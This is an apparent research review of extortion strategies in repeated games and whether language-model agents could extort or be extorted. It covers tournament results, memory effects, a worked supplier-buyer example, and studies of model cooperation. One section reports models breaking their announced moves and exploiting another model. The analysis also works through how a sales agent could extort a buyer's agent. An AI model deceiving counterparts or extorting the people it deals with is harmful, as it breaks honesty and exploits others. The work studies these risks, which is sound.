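Identifying a target as an extortioner requires both the error and the estimated factor. Always-defect has an error of only 0.06, but its estimated factor is negative, so it is not an extortioner. Win-stay, lose-shift has an estimated factor of 16, but the extortion formula describes it badly, with an error of 1.24.

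Some outcomes may never occur in a match. For instance, a target that always cooperates never sees how the other player responds to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with that player's overall rate of cooperation, but the target has to defect occasionally to see the actual response.

They applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies, with 2,000 rounds per match. The table shows some of the results.

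| Rank by score | Strategy | Points per round | Matches won | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained lookup table | 2.944 | 23% | 9% |
| 4 | PSO Gambler (one round of memory) | 2.908 | 21% | 13% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.638 | 0% | 16% |
| 88 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.616 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | Factor-2 extortioner | 1.821 | 85% | 65% |
| 203 | Always-defect | 1.808 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner won most of its matches but spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies did not extort one another, but their play against many low-ranking opponents closely fitted the extortion formula. Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies adapt, extorting weak opponents and cooperating with strong ones. In a simulation where successful strategies spread, the survivors also tended to adapt this way.

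A good fit to one match does not show that the strategy would have kept the same ratio if the opponent had played differently. Keeping that ratio however the opponent plays is what makes a true extortioner impossible to outscore. It can also take many rounds to tell whether a strategy is ZD. About ten rounds were enough to show that the top strategy was not, but some other pairings would have needed many more.

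### What the trained strategies remember

The lookup table at the top of this ranking came from earlier work by Harper and colleagues, who trained several kinds of strategy to earn the highest average score. Each kind stores the past differently:

- **Lookup table:** The strategy sees the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. There are 64 possible combinations, and the table gives a move for each.
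- **Gambler:** This is a lookup table that gives probabilities of cooperating. In the two-round version, training set 52 of the 64 to either 0 or 1.
- **Finite state machine:** The strategy is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, such as 16. Its state and the opponent's last move determine what it does next and which state it enters.
- **Hidden Markov model:** This resembles a finite state machine but moves between states at random, with trained probabilities.
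- **Neural network:** A small network receives 17 facts about the game, including recent moves, the round number, and how often each player has cooperated and defected.

Harper and colleagues entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 players. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and no player knew the length. They ran the tournament 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with a 5% chance that each move would be reversed.

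| Strategy | Score without noise | Score with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2.955 | Outside the top 15 |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| Finite state machine, 16 states | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Same machine type, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network, 5 hidden nodes | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| PSO Gambler, one round of memory | 2.901 | Outside the top 15 |
| Same network type, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
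| Desired Belief Strategy (designed by people) | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places. But PSO Gambler, which remembers only one round, scored 0.054 points less than the winner, so a longer memory added less than 2%. Giving PSO Gambler access to the first round as well raised its score to 2.912. Harper and colleagues found that tables with access to the opening moves generally did better, probably because early moves help identify the opponent.

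Noise made memory more valuable. The two-round lookup table fell out of the top 15, and Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds are too few to distinguish mistakes from probes, apologies and retaliation. Desired Belief Strategy, which uses a model of its opponent to estimate whether an unexpected move was an error, finished first in at least three quarters of the noisy tournaments but took six times as long to run as the trained finite state machine.

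None of the training produced an extortioner. Harper and colleagues think this may be because several of the training opponents retaliated harshly. They add that training a strategy to maximize its winning margin, rather than its own score, might produce something closer to extortion.

The strategies were trained against many of the players they later met, so their results may not carry over to a different set of players. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, show how much the set of players matters. They restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly copies the other player's last move, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the other player has cooperated and starts defecting if that player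 looks random or hostile. When the researchers added newer strategies, they found that the original set of players had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

### Cooperating fully without being outscored

Researchers classify many successful strategies as partners or rivals. A *partner* cooperates fully with a copy of itself and never lets an opponent earn more than R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. A *rival* never lets an opponent outscore it. Generous ZD strategies are partners, while extortioners and always-defect are rivals. A *friendly rival* is both, so it earns R against a copy of itself and no opponent can outscore it.

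Tit-for-tat is a friendly rival if nobody makes mistakes, but no memory-one strategy qualifies if players sometimes do. Wang and Lin showed that a rival generally needs p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1. Suppose two copies of such a strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, they return to mutual cooperation with probability p2 × p3 and fall into mutual defection with probability (1 − p2)(1 − p3). Mutual defection is at least as likely as mutual cooperation, because the difference between the two probabilities is 1 − p2 − p3, which is never negative.

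A slip is therefore at least as likely to end in mutual defection as in renewed cooperation. Because p4 is 0, mutual defection then lasts until someone slips again. When slips are rare, two copies cooperate with each other in at most about half of their rounds and average no more than 2 points per round. Two copies of tit-for-tat, which take turns defecting after a slip, do slightly better, averaging 2.25.

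A longer memory solves this problem. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, describe a strategy called CAPRI, which in the two-player game remembers three rounds. Its name comes from its rules:

- **Cooperate** if both players cooperated in the last round.
- **Accept** punishment by cooperating if you have defected at least as often as the other player since the last mutual cooperation.
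- **Punish** by defecting if the other player has defected more often since then.
- **Recover** by cooperating if mutual cooperation is no longer in memory and exactly one player cooperated in the last round.
- **In** all other cases, defect.

Some further limits apply when one player has defected much more often than the other within the remembered rounds.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use CAPRI, and Alice defects by mistake. In the next round, Bob defects to punish her, and she accepts the punishment by cooperating. Each has now defected once, so both cooperate again. Each scores 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns defecting. If Alice looked only at the last round, she could not tell whether Bob was punishing her or attacking her.

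Two CAPRI players can still fall into mutual defection, but only after two mistakes close together. A single mistake can then return them to cooperation, so they cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are rare. With n players, Murase and Baek's strategy needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds, and any friendly rival needs at least n.

CAPRI does not restore lasting cooperation with a fixed extortioner. Once the factor-3 extortioner breaks mutual cooperation, the two players eventually settle into permanent mutual defection and get 1 point each.

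Friendly rivals are also rare. Only about eight of the 65,536 two-round strategies that involve no randomness qualify. Murase and Baek (2023) tested whether such strategies evolve in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*. When everyone could meet everyone else, remembering three rounds instead of one made little difference, and friendly rivals made up only about 0.1% of the population. Ordinary partners did well in large populations, and ordinary rivals did well in small ones.

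The result changed when players met only members of their own small group but sometimes copied successful outsiders. Outscoring the other members helps a strategy take over a small group, but the strategy spreads to other groups only if the players using it earn high scores. Friendly rivals can do both, so they became dominant, and cooperation came close to its maximum even when it brought only a small benefit.

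*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* identifies partners among strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves. It reports that these partners can sustain full cooperation even if the opponent remembers more than they do.

Memory appears to play a larger role in a simulation by Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*. Strategies that remembered two rounds made up 61% of a population of 100 players, and players cooperated 81% of the time. Cooperation held up until about 15% of moves went wrong. But the simulation included only three particular two-round strategies, so their success doesn't show that remembering a second round helps in general.

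### A longer memory does not allow harsher terms

Memory might also help the extortioner. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* extends zero-determinant (ZD) strategies to players who remember two rounds, but it was unclear whether such players could impose anything that simpler ones could not.

In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) studied games with a random end. They proved that if a player can enforce a relation between the two players' expected payoffs using a strategy with any length of memory, the player can also enforce it with a strategy that looks back only one round.

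A player with a reactive learning strategy remembers the other player's last move, as a memory-one player does, but it remembers its own last *probability* of cooperating instead of the move it actually made. Suppose the factor-3 extortioner cooperated with probability 1/2 in the last round and the target cooperated. A memory-one extortioner would now cooperate with probability 11/13 if it had cooperated and 7/26 if it had defected. The reactive learning version would use the average of the two, about 0.56, whichever move it had made. In an endless game, both versions enforce the same relation on average.

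Dimou and McAvoy also give a formula for the lowest continuation probability (w) at which a player can enforce a given relation. Their proof covers memories of any length, so an extortioner cannot make up for too short a game by remembering more of it. An agent's developer can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether a relation is enforceable and to construct a strategy that enforces it. This method remains practical when the game has many possible moves.

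An extortioner that remembers more can still choose its targets better. It might extort players who give in and offer an equal split to those who resist, as the top strategies in Knight and colleagues' tournament seemed to do. It then no longer enforces the same relation against every player, and a target that learns how it chooses has a reason to resist.

### What an AI agent keeps of the past

An AI agent may have every earlier move in its context window, which is the text its language model can take into account at once. Software may replace those moves with a summary to save space. The agent may also keep a record after the interaction ends, so that it can recognise the same supplier or customer next time.

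A summary can preserve everything Knight and colleagues' method needs. The agent only has to keep eight totals, the number of times the other player cooperated and defected after each of the four outcomes. But a summary that gives only the overall rate of cooperation can be misleading.

Suppose an agent has always cooperated, and the other player has cooperated in 64% of rounds. The other player could be the factor-3 extortioner, or it could be cooperating at random with that probability. Continued cooperation earns the agent 1.91 points a round in both cases. Constant defection would earn it 3.55 against the random player but only 1 against the extortioner. The agent does best by defecting against the random player and cooperating with the extortioner, but it can't tell them apart from the overall cooperation rate alone.

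### Experiments that vary how much a model sees

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of past rounds language models can see affects their cooperation. They used seven open models in four games, with two or three copies of the same model in each match. Matches lasted up to 500 rounds, and the prompt gave the probability of another round, typically 99%. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran each setting three times.

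The table shows how often the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3% to 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

Every model cooperated almost fully when it could see one past round. With more history, cooperation fell sharply in GPT-OSS-20B and slightly in Mistral-7B, while the other five models kept cooperating.

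The decline was more common in the other games. In a game where three players contribute to a shared pool, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 4% with 80. In a game about trusting another player, Gemma-3-12B's fell from 51% to 10%. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cases of what they call the memory curse. But some of these declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell only from 38% to 35%.

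They then tested whether the length of the history or its content had reduced cooperation. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which suggests that the models were reacting mainly to the defections they could see rather than to the length of the prompt. With 80 visible rounds, one defection stays in the prompt for the next 80 rounds and can trigger further retaliation.

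Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw two. The long-memory agents usually cooperated less than their partners. For Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the difference was 28 percentage points. Asking the models to answer without written reasoning generally reduced the decline in cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it.

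In another test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the contribution game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They selected the examples for their reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly just to cooperate.

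An extortioner gains most from a player that always cooperates. The experiments matched each model only with copies of itself, so they do not show whether the trained model would resist an extortioner or even a constant defector. They also do not show that a short memory is safer. An agent that sees only two rounds is equally quick to forgive a partner's mistake and a partner's extortion.

How a prompt presents the history may matter as well as how much history it includes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a test for this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The game stays the same while the format of the memory, the wording of the rules and the description of the player vary, with 30 simulations for each version. The model plays against a copy of itself and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.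 Adding an extortioner to the fixed strategies would show whether a longer record helps the model recognise extortion or only gives it more defections to retaliate against.

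## Whether language-model agents meet these conditions in use

In the theory of extortion, two players keep meeting, know what happened in the last round and cannot leave. Companies that use language-model agents may provide none of this. For one agent to extort another in practice, five conditions have to hold:

- The extortioner recognises the other party from one session to the next.
- It has a record of what both sides did last time.
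- It can estimate what each outcome is worth to both sides.
- It can commit to its strategy, and the target has reason to believe that it will not give way.
- The target cannot easily get better terms elsewhere.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent renegotiate every month. The sales agent cooperates by quoting its normal price and defects by adding a surcharge. The purchasing agent cooperates by ordering the full amount and paying promptly, and defects by cutting the order and paying late. If each point in the standard payoffs is worth $1,000, a sales agent that extorts with a factor of 3 averages about $3,730 a month against a purchasing agent that always cooperates, while the purchasing agent averages about $1,910. If both always cooperated, each would average $3,000.

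### Recognition and a record of past dealings

These two firms recognise each other easily, because their accounts stay the same when either firm replaces its software. A sales agent has more difficulty recognising buyers on a marketplace where they can open new accounts. If the agent cannot link this month's buyer to last month's, its price cannot depend on what the buyer did before, and the buyer does best by defecting, as in a single round.

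To use a memory-one extortion strategy, the sales agent needs only a record of both sides' moves from the previous month, which fits on one line of a customer database. But a language model starts each session with no information about earlier ones unless software adds a record to its prompt, and that record can go missing.

Let m be the chance each month that the sales agent loses its record and treats the buyer as a new customer. An exact extortioner must open with defection, so it adds a surcharge whenever this happens. Its actual chance of cooperating is therefore 1 − m times the probability in its strategy. The calculation is the same as for a game with a random end, with 1 − m in place of w, and it gives

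smallest χ = (2 + m)/(2 − 4m).

| Average time between lost records | Smallest χ | Buyer's monthly average if it always cooperates | Seller's monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | $2,740 | $3,170 |
| 6 months | 1.63 | $2,450 | $3,360 |
| 4 months | 2.25 | $2,140 | $3,570 |
| 3 months | 3.50 | $1,800 | $3,800 |
| 2 months | None | – | – |

Lost records therefore protect the buyer only if they are very frequent. At lower frequencies, they rule out mild demands but still allow harsh ones. The sales agent also has to adjust its strategy to account for lost records. If it uses the unadjusted factor-3 strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and loses its record more often than about once every eight months, the buyer does better by defecting after mutual cooperation.

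When the purchasing agent loses its record, a fixed extortioner's terms stay the same, but the agent may have to relearn that it earns more by cooperating. Relearning is slow when negotiations are monthly. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment became more cooperative with an extortioner over 500 rounds, which would take more than 40 years at one round a month. Agents that traded every hour would play 500 rounds in three weeks.

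### What each outcome is worth

The sales agent knows its own margins but usually doesn't know what the goods are worth to the buyer. If the buyer's gains are all half as large as the sales agent assumes, a strategy designed for a factor of 3 actually takes six dollars for each dollar the buyer gains.

An error about how much a single outcome is worth to the buyer can remove its reason to give in. Against the factor-3 strategy, a buyer that always cooperates gets mutual cooperation in 7/11 of the months and nothing in the others. If mutual cooperation is worth $2,000 to the buyer instead of $3,000, the buyer averages about $1,270 a month, only about $270 more than it could get by always defecting. If mutual cooperation is worth less than about $1,570, the buyer earns more by always defecting.

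To decide whether to give in or resist, the buyer similarly needs to know how much the seller would lose from a refusal, which the seller has no reason to reveal.

### Committing to a strategy

A language model that makes a new decision each month is a poor way for a firm to commit to a strategy, because the buyer's arguments enter the model's prompt and may change its decision. The firm can commit more firmly by writing the strategy in ordinary code and using the model only to talk with the buyer.

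In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma before play began. Each model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs. The researchers could inspect every program before it played, and a company could do the same before deploying an agent.

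With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. The aggressive strategies gained about twice as much above P, but both sides earned less than the 3.00 that pairs of cooperative strategies averaged. Claude's aggressive strategies barely outscored its cooperative ones, 1.42 points to 1.41. Both models' aggressive strategies did poorly in tournaments against 11 human-written strategies, although Willis and colleagues note that these aggressive strategies might do better against other opponents.

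These results come from two models that newer versions have since replaced. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But the firm can still rewrite the code, so a buyer that expects the sales manager to intervene after a bad quarter has less reason to give in.

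### When the buyer can leave

If there is a rival supplier, the buyer can leave instead of choosing between giving in and mutual defection. When the rival's terms are worth $2,500 a month (2.5 points), the buyer stays only if full cooperation with the extortioner brings at least that much. Full cooperation earns the buyer an average of 1 + 10/(3χ + 2) points, so the extortioner can demand a factor χ of at most about 1.56.

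If the sales agent also loses its record every six months on average, it cannot enforce an extortion factor below 1.63. The buyer will not accept one above 1.56, so exact extortion is impossible. The buyer loses this protection if the rival uses the same sales agent with the same strategy.

Switching suppliers also costs money. A buyer who leaves the factor-3 extortioner for the $2,500 offer gains about $590 a month, so a $5,000 switching cost would be worth paying only if the buyer expects to need the goods for at least nine more months. The longer the buyer expects to need them, the more the extortioner's future cooperation is worth, but the buyer also has more time to recover the cost of leaving.

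Frequent changes of partner can weaken ordinary cooperation too. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which repetition did less to sustain cooperation between language models when their partners varied. Easy exit limits extortion, but it may also reduce the cooperation that an extortionist could exploit.

### When a firm updates its model

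A new model may respond quite differently to the same history. In the prisoner's dilemma games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

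To see how this could affect extortion, suppose the purchasing agent cooperates at these rates whatever the sales agent does, and the sales agent uses the factor-3 strategy.

| Purchasing agent's model | Cooperation | Seller's monthly average | Buyer's monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | $2,570 | $1,520 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | $1,220 | $1,070 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | $1,280 | $1,090 |
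| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | $2,750 | $1,580 |

Real models respond to the other side's moves, so the table gives only a sense of scale. If the other side updates to a less cooperative model, the seller loses as much as it would from a deliberate refusal. But the new model may not cooperate more when the seller lowers its demand, and then the seller gains nothing by becoming fairer.

An extortion strategy written in code survives an update to the sales agent's model, but one that comes from the model's own tendencies, or from an instruction that the new model interprets differently, may be lost. If both firms know the update date in advance, the last month before it resembles a known last round, because the buyer can no longer expect the old agent to reward its cooperation.

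### Tests against fixed strategies

A purchasing agent without special training might still recognise an extortioner and respond well. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested language models against 240 established strategies with the standard payoffs. Games either lasted a known 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers ran every pairing with 20 random seeds and gave the models the full history of moves.

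The models reportedly did as well as or better than the best established strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They usually came to cooperate with cooperative opponents and defected more against hostile ones. They accumulated wins more slowly against opponents that adapted.

Singh and colleagues' test provides little evidence about extortion, because none of the strategies they name is an extortioner and they give no separate results for extortioners. They also count wins, which can be misleading. The extortioner in Knight and colleagues' tournament won most of its matches but had one of the lowest scores.

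The study has other weaknesses. It does not name the models, and it contradicts itself about whether they adapted faster or slower than people, a comparison that involved only ten participants. Some reported payoffs are impossible under the stated rules. For example, a player that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points, but the table lists 4.25.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found clearer differences in their 2025 tournaments, where Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. Both results come from models that are now outdated.

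Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, used newer models to simulate 104 agents that played the standard prisoner's dilemma in pairs for five rounds. In one condition, they instructed five of the agents to defect every time.

| Model | Cooperation without the defectors | Cooperation with five defectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.9% | 65.4% |

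These rates cover all the agents, so the five defectors' own moves account for only about 4.6 of the 12.4 percentage points by which GPT-5.5's cooperation rate fell. The other agents must also have cooperated less. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff per move fell by more than 30%, to 1.54 points.

An opponent that always defects never rewards cooperation, so the best reply is to defect too. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models would give in to an extortioner.

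### Inferring a strategy from play

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also tried to identify the strategies that language models use, in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They generated games played by four known strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. They then trained several classifiers (programs that assign examples to categories) to recognise the strategies from the moves. The best, a neural network designed for sequences, was right about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were mistakes.

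They then applied this classifier to ten-round games between language models and kept only the cases where it assigned one strategy a probability above 90%.

| Model | Most common strategy | Second most common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always-cooperate (31.7%) | Win-stay, lose-shift (29.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Win-stay, lose-shift (34.1%) | Always-cooperate (26.4%) |
| Mistral Large | Tit-for-tat (29.9%) | Always-cooperate (26.1%) |

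Llama 3.1 405B most often matched win-stay, lose-shift (46.5%), although the study's conclusion describes it as frequently using always-defect. All four models are outdated.

The classifier cannot identify an extortioner because none of its four categories is extortionate. It also cannot always distinguish cooperative strategies, because always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift produce the same moves if both players cooperate for all ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues therefore used additional rules to assign every label that fitted a game, so the percentages partly reflect this ambiguity. Knight and colleagues' method is more useful for detecting extortion because it measures how closely a player's responses fit the extortion formula.

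A target would have to make a similar inference during the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) concludes from earlier work that language models had only a limited ability to infer an opponent's strategy from past moves, even when they wrote out their reasoning.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers a more direct way to study this inference. After each sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's written reasoning in games against fixed opponents, the method estimates the probability the model assigns to facing an unconditional cooperator and the probability that it will defect. If researchers added an extortioner to the possible opponents, they could test whether a model gives in because it has identified the extortioner or for some other reason.

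### Announcements that models do not keep

Agents in use can also make promises and threats. The sales agent might promise to charge the normal price next month if the buyer places a full order now. That promise gives the buyer a reason to cooperate only if the buyer believes it.

Shi and colleagues tested whether language models follow through on such announcements. They put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The researchers used six games and ran each of 126 conditions 20 times.

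How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, the rates included:

- **GPT-5.2:** 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, and 96.7% in one where diners split a restaurant bill.
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** 0% in the lowest-effort game, and 61.9% in a game where one player must pay a cost or everyone loses.
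- **Llama 4 Maverick:** 10.2% in a game about overfishing, and 98.6% in one about going to a bar that is only fun when it isn't crowded.

In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in their private plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these plans, which are text the models generated, may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

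Agents that broke their announcements did not always hurt the others. In the restaurant game, each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all five do better if everyone orders a cheap one. The Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points. The GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they did so by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one. They averaged 2.00.

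Payoffs differed widely in mixed groups. The table shows the restaurant game when the one agent running a different model from the others announced its move first.

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

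Llama ordered cheap meals when the others announced that they would, while the others ordered expensive meals whatever Llama announced. Letting Llama see the others' announcements before making its own lowered its average further, to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, although Llama saw the results after each one.

The other agents exploited Llama but did not extort it. Llama could have secured at least 2.00 points by always ordering an expensive meal, and the others did not reward it for ordering cheap ones.

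The result matters for extortion because it shows that a model can keep accepting bad terms for ten rounds. However, the differences were much smaller in the other games, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

### Models that advise many clients

A few models may advise millions of people or software agents, some of whom deal with each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. Each provider instructs many clients, who do as they are told in games against randomly chosen opponents. The provider tries to maximise its clients' combined payoff. It knows what share of clients each provider advises, but not which provider advised the opponent in any particular game.

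Sharing a provider can produce cooperation even in a single round. Suppose one provider advises 90% of clients and another advises 10%, in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best by telling them all to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet the large provider's clients, so it does best by telling its own to defect. The large provider's clients average 2.7 points, and the small provider's average 4.6. Shaki and colleagues use different payoffs and also find that a large market share is a disadvantage.

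Repeated play lets providers punish one another, but they first have to work out whom to punish. In the study's example, investigators separately question the planner, burglar and driver of a heist, and each must name one of the other two as responsible. If each is named once, all three go free and get 0. If two of them name the third, that person loses 2.1 and the other two gain 1 each.

Three providers advise the people in these roles. Each advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. They can keep everyone at 0 if planners name burglars, burglars name drivers and drivers name planners. If 1% of burglars name planners instead, everyone can see that some provider has broken the arrangement, but any of the three could be responsible, because each advises at least 10% of burglars.

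The solution is to investigate one provider at a time. The provider under investigation occasionally makes a test move at a random time the others cannot predict. For example, a provider that advises 10% of burglars might tell them all to name the planner. If 11% of all burglars then do so, another provider must also have deviated, because the provider under investigation controls only 10%. The others then clear the provider under investigation and move on to the next one.

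If the deviations never exceed what the provider under investigation could cause alone, the other providers count them. If that provider deviates much more often than its test moves require, they punish it for a fixed number of rounds. A provider that stays close to the expected number of deviations can gain only a little by cheating.

Shaki and colleagues use this method to prove a folk theorem. If providers care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself, and no provider can then gain more than a small amount by deviating.

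The theorem covers unequal divisions as well as fair cooperation, so it does not predict which outcome the providers would reach. It also does not imply that any provider could fix the relation between the payoffs on its own, as an extortioner can, because the punishment requires the other providers to act together.

The proof assumes that clients follow the instructions they are given. To support this, Shaki and colleagues cite research on people's reliance on AI advice, including a study in which participants agreed with an incorrect answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. They also assume that clients stay with the same provider, but a provider that accepts poor terms for its clients could lose them to a competitor, just as an extortionate supplier can lose its customers. They say the work describes a possible future development, not current systems.

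### What simple games can predict

One objection to all these experiments is that games with two moves and stated payoffs reveal little about agents that negotiate in ordinary language. Several results support this objection. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were smaller, while Mistral Large defected more when they were larger. The models also behaved differently in English and Vietnamese.

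Cooperation in one game may not carry over to another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained with other models. Models may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from their training data. When Willis and colleagues described it as a trade negotiation or a similar situation, the models still produced familiar game-theory strategies.

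One argument for simple games is that they isolate incentives. A researcher can change only the chance of another round, or only the length of the record, and see what difference it makes. The best response to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed is also the same whichever language model the purchasing agent uses.

This reply is convincing only where the real choices resemble those in the game. When firms can choose any level of output, Ueda and colleagues found no extortionate strategies of the kind they studied, because a rival could do too much damage by flooding the market. A purchasing agent that can cancel the contract, delay payment or complain to the supplier's managers may have similar power. Simple games are therefore more useful for finding situations where extortion could benefit an agent than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

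The studies discussed here are experiments, simulations and theory, and none documents extortion between deployed agents. None of the tests on untrained language models reports how a model responded to a known extortioner. Researchers could test this by putting a current model in the purchasing agent's place against a factor-3 sales agent, then varying whether the record carries over from month to month and whether a rival supplier makes an offer.
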